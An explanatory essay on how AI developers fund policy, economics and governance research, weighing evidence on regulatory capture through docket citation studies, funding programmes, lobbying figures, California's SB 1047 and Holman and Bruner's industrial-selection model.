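# AI developers' funding of policy, economics and governance research, and its effect on how regulation is framed

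## How AI developers pay for policy research, and the argument about it

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train advanced general-purpose models. They also pay for policy research, which is research meant to inform public decisions. It covers how governments should regulate AI, how the public should have a say in it, and what it will do to jobs and incomes. Some of this research appears in academic journals, but a lot of it is released in reports, briefs and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) written for officials.

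Critics say the developers' money tilts this research towards policies that suit the developers, usually voluntary frameworks and compute thresholds. A voluntary framework is a set of published commitments on testing and safeguards that a developer writes and can revise itself. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once the computation used to train it passes a set number of operations. The critics say that research suffers on liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm), competition law, and binding legal limits on what a developer may build or release. If they are right, even a lawmaker who has taken no money from developers could end up choosing from a set of options that developers helped to shape.

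### Who produces the research, and how it reaches law

Most policy research on AI comes from universities, the developers' own teams, and think tanks, which write for policymakers and rely largely on grants and donations. People often move between these places, so a researcher's current employer is often not the only organisation that has paid for their work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the AI organisation Guidelight and was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, and the AI programme director at a philanthropic funder.

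Research gets into law by several routes. A legislative committee may call a researcher to testify, and the written statement then becomes part of the official record. Staff who draft a bill need definitions, numerical cut-offs and enforcement schemes, and they may take them from whichever report already contains them. This borrowing is hard to trace because statutes don't cite their sources.

Public comments are easier to trace. In the United States, Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also issue requests for information, sometimes long before they propose a rule. They keep most of these documents in public files called dockets, so outsiders can count who cited what.

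In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the sources cited in comments on 40 AI dockets at ten federal agencies. They excluded attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments, more of them from businesses than from any other group. They used a language model to extract the citations (about four in five of those it extracted matched a hand-labelled sample) and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

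Tran and colleagues tested a worry about a form of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Companies know more about AI than regulators do, so they might swamp an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nine or ten. Comments from civil society groups and government bodies were close behind those from universities. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Companies mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and the associations that represent them divide the work.

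They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was instead concentrated in particular organisations. Of the 779 commenters whose self-citations they counted, 38 produced 55% of the total, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

So companies do not appear to be submitting large amounts of research to the dockets. But the study sorts comments by who submitted them and cited papers by where their authors work, and does not record who funded the work. A university paper written on a developer's grant counts as university research. If universities and civil society groups are the ones bringing research to regulators, who funds them matters more. A citation is also not the same as influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules,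 which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also note that AI companies have a large advantage over other groups in media, lobbying and congressional testimony.

### The kinds of support

Developers support policy research in at least seven ways, and these differ in who picks the question, who holds the data and who decides on publication. Contracts vary, but the usual arrangements look something like this:

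| Kind of support | Who picks the question | Who holds the data | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Grants | The researcher, within themes the funder sets | Usually the researcher | Usually the researcher |
| API credits (prepaid use of a developer's models) | The researcher, within the programme's terms | The researcher keeps the outputs; the developer keeps the model | Usually the researcher |
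| Access to usage data | Both, since the developer must agree to the use | The developer | The researcher, often after a review by the developer |
| Co-authorship | Both sides, by negotiation | Usually the developer | Both sides, and either can hold a paper up |
| Fellowships | The fellow, within the programme's scope | Depends on where the fellow works | The developer if the fellow works inside it, otherwise the fellow |
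| Convenings (workshops, expert meetings) | Whoever sets the agenda and the guest list | Often there is none | Whoever writes up the meeting |

In-house research gives the company the most control. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. Their examples come mostly from social media. For instance, four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had deleted and edited evidence about children's safety in its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. This doesn't make in-house work bad, and often nobody else could do it, because only the company can see how people use the product. But outsiders reading the published papers cannot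 tell what the company left unpublished.

With grants, the funder's influence comes earlier, in the call for proposals. Google gave its 2025 academic research awards to 56 projects led by 84 researchers in 12 countries. The winners can reach their own conclusions, but Google chose the categories, one of which was work that uses frontier models to improve digital safety and privacy.

API credits steer research in a less obvious way, because they are worth a lot to someone who wants to run a model thousands of times and almost nothing to someone who studies merger law. A programme that pays in credits will therefore attract people who test models, even if nobody intended it to.

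Usage data is the scarcest of these goods. Anthropic and OpenAI both run economics programmes that draw on records of how people use their models, which no university can collect itself. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026) reports that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. The respondents were members of the coalition, which campaigns on this subject, so the figure cannot be generalised to all researchers, but the complaint is consistent with the table.

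### From ethics units to think-tank funds

AI developers' funding of policy research took its present form about a decade ago. In September 2016 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier, joined Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft in founding the Partnership on AI. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, presented it as a non-profit forum for collaboration and accountability. It was an early convening body, founded by commercial rivals.

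A year later DeepMind opened a unit to study the social effects of AI and fund outside research on them. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, promised advice from outside fellows and praised scholars who had written critically about algorithms in criminal justice, but gave no sums. The unit started with eight full-time researchers, six fellows and nine partner institutions, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. Science Trends' summary of the unit's principles, in *Google's DeepMind Launches AI Ethics Research Unit*, included a promise that its research grants would be unrestricted. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* later reported such grants to several universities, along with support for public discussions and citizens' juries run by the Royal Society and the RSA, two British learned bodies.

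After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI developers spent more on policy research, and more of the money went to organisations close to government. In 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in public input into AI behaviour. That September Google's charitable arm, Google.org, put $20 million into the Digital Futures Project, a programme to fund think tanks and academic institutions. *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) lists ten initial recipients. Four work mainly on security and foreign policy: the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Security and Technology. The other six are Brookings, the Aspen Institute, SeedAI, the R Street Institute, MIT's Work of the Future project and the Leadership Conference Education Fund.

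The list is politically mixed. The Leadership Conference comes out of the civil rights movement, and R Street favours free markets. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* added recipients in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.

Gosselink described the recipients as independent thinkers and gave examples of the questions Google wanted them to explore: how AI will affect global security and labour, how governments can use it to raise productivity, and which governance structures and "cross-industry efforts" best promote responsible innovation. In April 2026 Google added $15 million, bringing the total to over $35 million. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) set three themes for the new group: work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance. The second theme covers the energy and infrastructure that AI requires. This subject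 was absent from the 2023 examples and is of direct commercial interest to a company that builds data centres. Neither announcement mentions liability, competition law or binding limits, though "governance" could cover all three. Neither gives the amount for each recipient.

These sums look small beside election spending, but less so beside lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $37 million lobbying the US federal government between the start of 2024 and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Google's fund committed close to that amount worldwide in two and a half years. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US campaigns, put $79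 million of AI-linked money into 68 congressional races in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and allied groups at over $180 million, about five times the Google fund. It lists OpenAI among the donors, but OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that its president, Greg Brockman, donates in a personal capacity. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit tied to a rival network, on condition that none of it goes to elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The comparison with research funding is rough, because the research figure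 covers one fund at one company and leaves out in-house salaries, API credits and data access. A smaller sum also need not mean a smaller effect, since a think-tank report costs far less than a Senate campaign.

### The critics' argument in four premises

Critics put the case in different ways, but most versions need something like these steps:

1. Developers fund a significant part of policy research on AI.
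2. That funding affects what researchers study or publish.
3. The framings it favours suit the funders.
4. Research on accountability, competition and binding limits loses out.

A framing is a way of presenting an issue that makes some problems and remedies prominent and others easy to overlook. A reader can accept the first two premises and reject the rest, or think the fourth is true for reasons unrelated to developers.

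The first premise is about the share of research funding that comes from developers, so testing it requires an estimate of the field's total funding. Thirty-five million dollars is a lot of money for a few dozen institutes and may or may not be a lot for the whole field. The best evidence would be an audit of think-tank budgets and of the funding statements in papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that auditing papers is feasible, since it draws on their acknowledgements as well as on authors' employers. But it covers AI research in general, and this kind of count misses undisclosed sponsorship. The premise would look weak if most of the money came from governments and foundations. Bak-Coleman, for one, traces the growth of many AI evaluation groups to donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks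 from AI. This does not reassure Bak-Coleman, because the same groups are also closely entangled with industry, but that is a different claim from saying that developers fund them.

The second premise doesn't require proof that a funder altered a result. A selection effect would be enough, because the choice of which projects and people to fund can change the body of research even if every study is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to medicine, tobacco and soft drinks, where industry-funded studies have tended to favour the industry. That makes the premise plausible for AI, but it isn't evidence about AI policy. Testing the premise would require comparing funded and unfunded work on the same question, or following the same scholars before and after a grant. If their topics did not change and they kept publishing things the funder disliked, that would count against the premise. A shift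 in topics and a shift in findings also need separate proof, because a grant programme could easily cause the first without the second.

The third premise can lead people to infer influence from who benefits. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026), for example, attributes European think tanks' preference for soft regulation to capture by industry. If institutes that take no technology money recommend soft regulation just as often, the funding explains little. Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The same applies to a match between a report and its funder's preferences. Developers and their executives also disagree with each other. In the 2026 elections, Brockman's money went to a network that wants light regulation and Anthropic's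 to the camp that wants stronger safeguards, so a framing that suits one company may not suit another. Anyone relying on the premise therefore needs to identify the funder and show what that funder gains.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it concerns research that may not exist. Its strongest form is crowding out, in which one kind of research declines because money or researchers move to another. Showing this would require counting papers, grants and academic posts on liability, competition and binding limits over several years, comparing them with those on the favoured topics, and making a reasonable guess at what would have happened without the developers' money. Growth in the neglected fields would rule out an outright decline, but their share of research could still have fallen if other fields grew faster. Counter-examples are also some evidence against the premise.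 *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how open the major AI companies are, and it comes from a Stanford centre with industry affiliations, which the paper discloses and says had no effect on the results. But one well-known project at a rich university is weak evidence about research elsewhere. The most helpful records would be the funders' own files of rejected applications, which would show whether proposals on liability or competition law were rejected or never submitted.

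## When a rule is convenient to established AI companies

Critics who say that developers' money favours convenient ideas can mean at least three things by "convenient". A rule may suit an incumbent (a developer already established in the market) because it costs smaller rivals more, or because it is too weak to constrain anyone. A framing may also suit an incumbent by leaving the remedy to others, such as governments, workers or users. People often confuse these three because the company benefits in each case, but each requires different evidence, and a policy that serves an incumbent in one of these ways can hurt it in another.

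### Rules that keep rivals out

The idea that companies might want regulation owes a lot to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He listed four things an industry might want from the government's power to compel people: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, action against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. He thought an industry would generally prefer entry control to cash, because new companies would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples of entry control was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

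Stigler's evidence for his thesis was thin. He found that American states with shorter railway hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he took this as a sign that railways were holding back a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that states with longer hauls may instead have fewer people per square mile, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous there. They add that the theory fitted badly with what happened next, when the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry had opposed. They also object that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests, when a rule can serve both.

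This last objection matters for AI, where most proposed rules are about safety. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, gives the example of drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily than small ones, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Few people would abolish drug trials for that reason. So showing that an AI rule helps large developers is not enough to show that it is a bad rule.

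The advantage comes from fixed costs. Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $10 million a year in staff, testing and audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, compliance would use up 50% of the small firm's profit and 0.5% of the large firm's.

Now suppose lawmakers exempt every firm with revenue below $500 million. The large firm still pays $10 million and the small firm pays nothing, so the advantage shifts to the small firm.

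| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% of revenue | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% of revenue | 1.7% of revenue |
| $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |

The firm in the middle row is now the worst off, because it competes with smaller firms that pay nothing and a much larger firm for which the cost is negligible. An incumbent might still like a law with an exemption if its closest challengers are just too large to qualify for it, but it would be inaccurate to call that law a direct burden on startups. If the cost rose in proportion to revenue, the large firm would have no advantage even without an exemption.

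Exemptions of this sort are consistent with Stigler's theory, because he noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

### Rules that constrain nobody

The other common complaint is that developers want no binding rules, or only rules that require what they already do. A company with that aim would lobby for voluntary frameworks and against demanding rules such as licences or government approval before release, whereas a company that wants to keep rivals out would lobby for those demanding rules to apply to everyone. If funding works as the critics say, the research each company pays for should support the positions it lobbies for.

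Critics therefore have to say which charge they are making. If they treat both support for licensing and opposition to it as proof that a developer is seeking capture, no evidence could count against their claim.

Specialists seem to worry more about weak rules than about rules that favor established companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet built successful businesses to protect, an argument that weakens as their revenues grow. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when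 a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The two charges can both be true. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then has little more to spend, while its competitors have to catch up.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. Experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which questions people debate, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13; academic capture, meaning influence through universities and researchers, in 10; and donations and gifts in only four. As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees described companies hosting workshops on which harms matter most and publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. They also said that corporate money and computing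 power steer what academic laboratories study, and several thought the same could happen in think tanks.

These counts show that people close to policymaking regard research funding as a channel of influence, but they don't measure how strong it is. Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, and they approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They would have had trouble agreeing on how to tell, because Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring an outcome against the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

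Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, which runs from lobbying and bribery to research funding and hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from the periods around four events: the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing articles about regulation and capture. (The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coverage of the four events, which is wrong.)

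Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of the Reuters ones, and moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%. So the totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose their articles. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They then settled the disagreements by discussion.

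An "instance" in this study is a report of a tactic, whether or not it affected any law, so the 249 instances can't all be counted as capture in Wei and colleagues' sense. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not measure causal effects on regulation. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15. Both are arguments for weaker rules. None of the ten most frequent mechanisms came from the study's category for pressure on other companies in the market, where most attempts to hold back rivals would have been counted.

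Neither study can show what effect a grant has. Wei and colleagues collected opinions about influence, and Birhane and colleagues collected news reports, which seldom cover routine grants to think tanks.

### Remedies that fall to someone else

A framing can also help a company without making any rule weaker or stronger, by presenting a harm as serious but making other people responsible for dealing with it. Examples include arguments that governments should pay for safety research, that workers should retrain, or that users should check the model's output. One European think-tank executive described this pattern to Wei and colleagues as the law moving requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use the models.

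Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, makes this complaint about a policy paper that OpenAI published in April 2026 and backed with grants and API credits for research on its proposals. Salvaggio argues in Tech Policy Press that the paper makes developers responsible for testing a model before release and leaves the public responsible for most of what follows. Governments would develop tools to detect misuse, subsidise access to AI and help expand the energy supply it needs. Salvaggio objects that the public would pay for this while OpenAI got a bigger market.

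This fairly describes who pays, but it doesn't settle who should. Some of these jobs belong to governments, since no company can levy taxes or run a welfare system. The complaint is stronger where the developer could do the job itself. Salvaggio's best example is a recommendation to create structured ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. OpenAI could do this for its own models without waiting for anyone, as its 2023 grants for such experiments suggest.

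### The hard case: California's SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the legislature passed in August 2024, is a test case for all of these charges. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold, along with expensive modified versions of them.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol, with a redacted copy published. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside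 auditor every year. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and would have been barred from punishing employees who reported dangers to the state. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have started the planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

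The attorney general could have sued for damages and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would have been $10 million, the same sum as in the compliance example. But the maximum penalty would have risen with the cost of computing power, so the largest developers would have had the most to lose.

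Most large developers that took a position opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) did so in a letter to Wiener. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a business coalition, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill and objected to its liability and shutdown provisions, among others.

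Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that its requests included far fewer penalties where no harm had occurred, no new state division for frontier models, and no identity checks by cloud companies. Legislators accepted many of its amendments and rejected many others. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

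SB 1047 seems unlikely to have been a plan to burden small rivals, because few startups spend $100 million training a model. Opponents said startups would suffer anyway, because many of them build on models that larger companies release for free. Meta argued that developers would release fewer of these models if they feared liability for what other people did with them. That effect is possible, but the argument also suited Meta, which releases its Llama models this way.

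The opposition doesn't by itself show that large developers wanted weak rules. A company that hoped to keep rivals out would also have disliked this bill, since it exempted most of them. The companies' alternative proposals are more informative. A company trying to use regulation against its rivals, as Stigler described, would have asked the legislature to extend the duties to smaller firms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so in its letter of August 2024. OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of California, and Anthropic wanted narrower enforcement. Governor Newsom did object to the exemption, writing in his veto message of 29 September that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that by focusing on the largest it could give the public a false sense of security (Newsom, 2024).

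Anthropic's support fits the former staffer's theory about copying existing practice into law. In its letter, Anthropic noted that the protocols in the bill resembled policies that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that some competitors had none. But Google and OpenAI did not support the bill, so already having such policies can't fully explain Anthropic's support. Anthropic said it supported the bill because serious misuse might be one to three years away and the market would not prevent it. Both this reason and its commercial interest favored supporting the bill, and the letter doesn't show how much each mattered.

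OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. In its letter, OpenAI supported the aim of safe development and argued that risks to national security, such as biological weapons, were a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He had a point, since the letter was almost entirely about who should regulate. OpenAI also named three bills in Congress that it supported. By its own description, one would back the federal AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research computing, and one would fund AI education. None of these resembles a requirement that developers submit to audits.

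Salvaggio compares this record with an April 2026 paper in which OpenAI proposed auditing regimes, incident reporting and broader access to AI. SB 1047 had included audits, incident reports and CalCompute, and Salvaggio concludes that OpenAI was proposing ideas it had helped to defeat. The proposals match the bill closely on audits and incident reports, but less closely on access. CalCompute would have supplied computing power to researchers and startups, while much of the access that OpenAI wanted governments to subsidise was to models like its own. Salvaggio also allows for a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI objected to regulation by a state or to the bill's details, rather than to its goals. The 2024 letter supports that reading. A good test would be whether OpenAI backs a federal bill with comparable duties and penalties.

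The claim that OpenAI "helped to kill" the bill is also difficult to prove. OpenAI lobbied for the veto and Newsom vetoed the bill, but his veto message rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, a view close to OpenAI's main argument. Lobbying may still have influenced him, since a veto message gives only the reasons a governor chooses to publish.

### A test for convenience

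SB 1047 suggests a way to check whether a framing in a piece of funded research is convenient to the company that paid for it:

1. Work out who would have to act, and who would pay, if lawmakers adopted the framing.
2. Find out what the funder did when a similar remedy was in an actual bill. Letters, testimony and lobbying disclosures are all useful here.
3. Identify the rule that the funder would probably face otherwise, and compare the cost of the two.

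A paper's framing of regulation is convenient for its funder if it would leave the funder better off than the likely alternative and the funder has lobbied in the same direction. If the funder opposed the same remedy when it appeared in a bill, a critic who calls the framing convenient has to explain that opposition.

The lobbying record should include trade associations, because a company can stay quiet while its association objects. Two of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees said that larger companies may have more control over what associations decide. An analysis of a later California bill on frontier models, prepared for the State Assembly, listed Anthropic in support, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group in opposition, and three other business associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. If a developer belongs to one of those groups and has said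 nothing itself, the group's position is some evidence of the developer's, though weaker than a signed letter.

The answer often depends on the third step. If Anthropic funded a report in favour of mandatory safety protocols whose contents each company writes for itself, the proposed rule would burden Anthropic more than no law at all, but less than the original SB 1047, which had a state division issuing detailed guidance and penalties before any harm. Anthropic lobbied to change the bill in roughly this way. Similarly, if OpenAI had funded a report arguing that only Congress should regulate frontier models, that framing would have been very convenient for the company in September 2024, when SB 1047 was on the governor's desk and no comparable federal law was close to passing. The same report would be inconvenient if Congress were about to pass a stricter law than California's.

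## How a funder can shape research without dictating results

A developer that would benefit from a report in favour of leaving regulation to Congress can pay for more of the time of some scholars who already hold that view, without dictating what they write. Looking for conclusions that were changed to suit the funder would not reveal this influence, because the scholars held their view before they were funded.

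### From the call for proposals to the next job

A funder can steer research before anyone has applied. Suppose a developer invites proposals on "helping workers adapt to AI". A labour economist can apply with work already under way. A lawyer who studies whether developers should compensate people harmed by their products would have to distort the project to qualify, so most such lawyers won't apply. The developer then never has to reject a proposal on liability, so its records contain no evidence of bias. Application forms and minimum grant sizes can have similar effects. A large minimum favours institutes over scholars who work alone.

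In a 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call one version of this "industrial distraction". A company funds sound research on other causes of a harm, and attention drifts away from its product. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false posts. The research may be good and the labels may work, but this approach treats misinformation as something users do rather than something a platform's design encourages. The AI equivalent would be funding research on retraining workers.

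The funder chooses among the applications it receives. It may prefer people whose earlier work it liked, but an honest funder looking for good researchers would do the same. The effects of this choice build up over time, and Holman and Bruner's model of that process is described below.

Control of data matters most when only the company has the records. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users whose political leanings Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that the omission was deliberate. In a later project on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and an outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The same problem could affect economists who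 rely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage records, but it would hardly affect a law professor, who works from statutes and court decisions.

A company that controls publication can hold back unwelcome results and choose how strict a statistical test to apply. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two pieces of research involving Meta. In an internal study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value (the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. In the election project, the researchers corrected their p-values for the number of tests they ran. One result was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stayed off the platform. Its p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after the correction, so the team reported it as not significant, although it was still below the 0.1 threshold used in the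 internal study. The correction is good practice, and different teams made these choices, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the research on benefits had to meet a less strict standard.

Self-censorship is harder to observe because it leaves no record. Researchers who depend on a platform for access may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected without its help. A think tank hoping to renew a grant may drop a recommendation before anyone at the company sees the draft. A policy specialist who might want to work for a developer in five years also has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, even if the developer has never offered anything.

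### One hundred honest researchers

Funding could change a field even without any of this pressure. Suppose 100 honest researchers each write one paper a year. Fifty study how workers can adapt to AI, and 50 study developers' liability. If a developer funds the first group, and the extra assistants and data double that group's output, it will write 100 papers a year while the liability group still writes 50.

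| Situation | Adaptation papers | Liability papers | Adaptation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer funding | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Funding doubles output on adaptation | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Ten liability researchers also switch | 120 | 40 | 75% |

With the funding alone, the liability researchers publish as much as before, but there is a selection effect. A legislative aide who picks 12 papers at random would now expect eight on adaptation and four on liability, instead of six of each. Crowding out begins only when the ten researchers switch, because liability output then falls from 50 papers to 40.

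The example can't show whether funding changes findings, because every paper in it reaches the conclusion it would have reached anyway. It also doesn't show that 67% is too high, since adaptation may have deserved more attention than it was getting. And other funders do nothing in the example, but a foundation that noticed the imbalance could pay for more research on liability.

Crowding out can also happen if no researcher switches subject. Suppose 12 researchers retire, six from each group, and 12 newcomers choose their subject in proportion to what the field publishes. Eight will choose adaptation and four will choose liability. The adaptation group will then have 52 members producing 104 papers, and the liability group will have 48 members producing 48. Liability research will keep shrinking for as long as the funding continues and newcomers choose their subject this way.

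### Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner use this kind of turnover to show that funding can also change what a field believes. They were inspired by research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, in which manufacturers backed researchers who measured whether a drug steadied the heartbeat rather than those who waited to see whether patients survived. The researchers they backed already held their views when the companies found them.

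The model is a computer simulation of 20 researchers and two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, which the industry sells, succeeds 45% of the time. The researchers don't know these figures. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each researcher tests whichever treatment they believe is better. An unfunded researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials.
2. The researchers revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
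3. There is a small chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer then arrives and adopts the methods of someone already in the field.

Researchers use different methods, and one may count an outcome as a success when another would not. The model represents this by giving each researcher a personal success rate for each treatment, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. A wider curve means more diverse methods. Some researchers will have methods that make treatment B look better than treatment A, and they will report this honestly.

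The industry funds anyone whose method overstates B's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, that means methods that give B a success rate above 48%. The money pays for extra trials, which give the researcher's results more weight with colleagues and make newcomers more likely to adopt the researcher's methods. The chance that a newcomer copies researcher *k* is *E*ₖ, the number of trials *k* runs, divided by the total number of trials that everyone runs. If funding raises a researcher's trials from 75 to 175, that researcher is 2.3 times as likely to be copied as an unfunded colleague who runs 75.

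In Holman and Bruner's model, funding never directly alters a researcher's beliefs, and nobody cheats. Even so, a small amount of industry money makes the research community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money makes the problem worse. Funding has no such effect when all the researchers use the same methods, because the industry then has no basis for choosing whom to fund.

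Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public funder that supported the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because industry money had raised the output of the researchers industry favoured, making them more likely to qualify for public money too. The public funder helped only if it ignored work that industry had paid for. A public grant on a scholar's CV therefore doesn't show that a developer's money had no effect, since that money may have helped the scholar win the grant.

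A weakness of the model is its assumption that the industry knows every researcher's bias in advance. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that nobody could know this. They built a version in which the funder starts without this knowledge and learns whom to back from researchers' results. The funder could still lead the community to the wrong answer, and did so more easily when methods were more diverse. Adding a second funder that chose projects at random seemed to counteract the bias.

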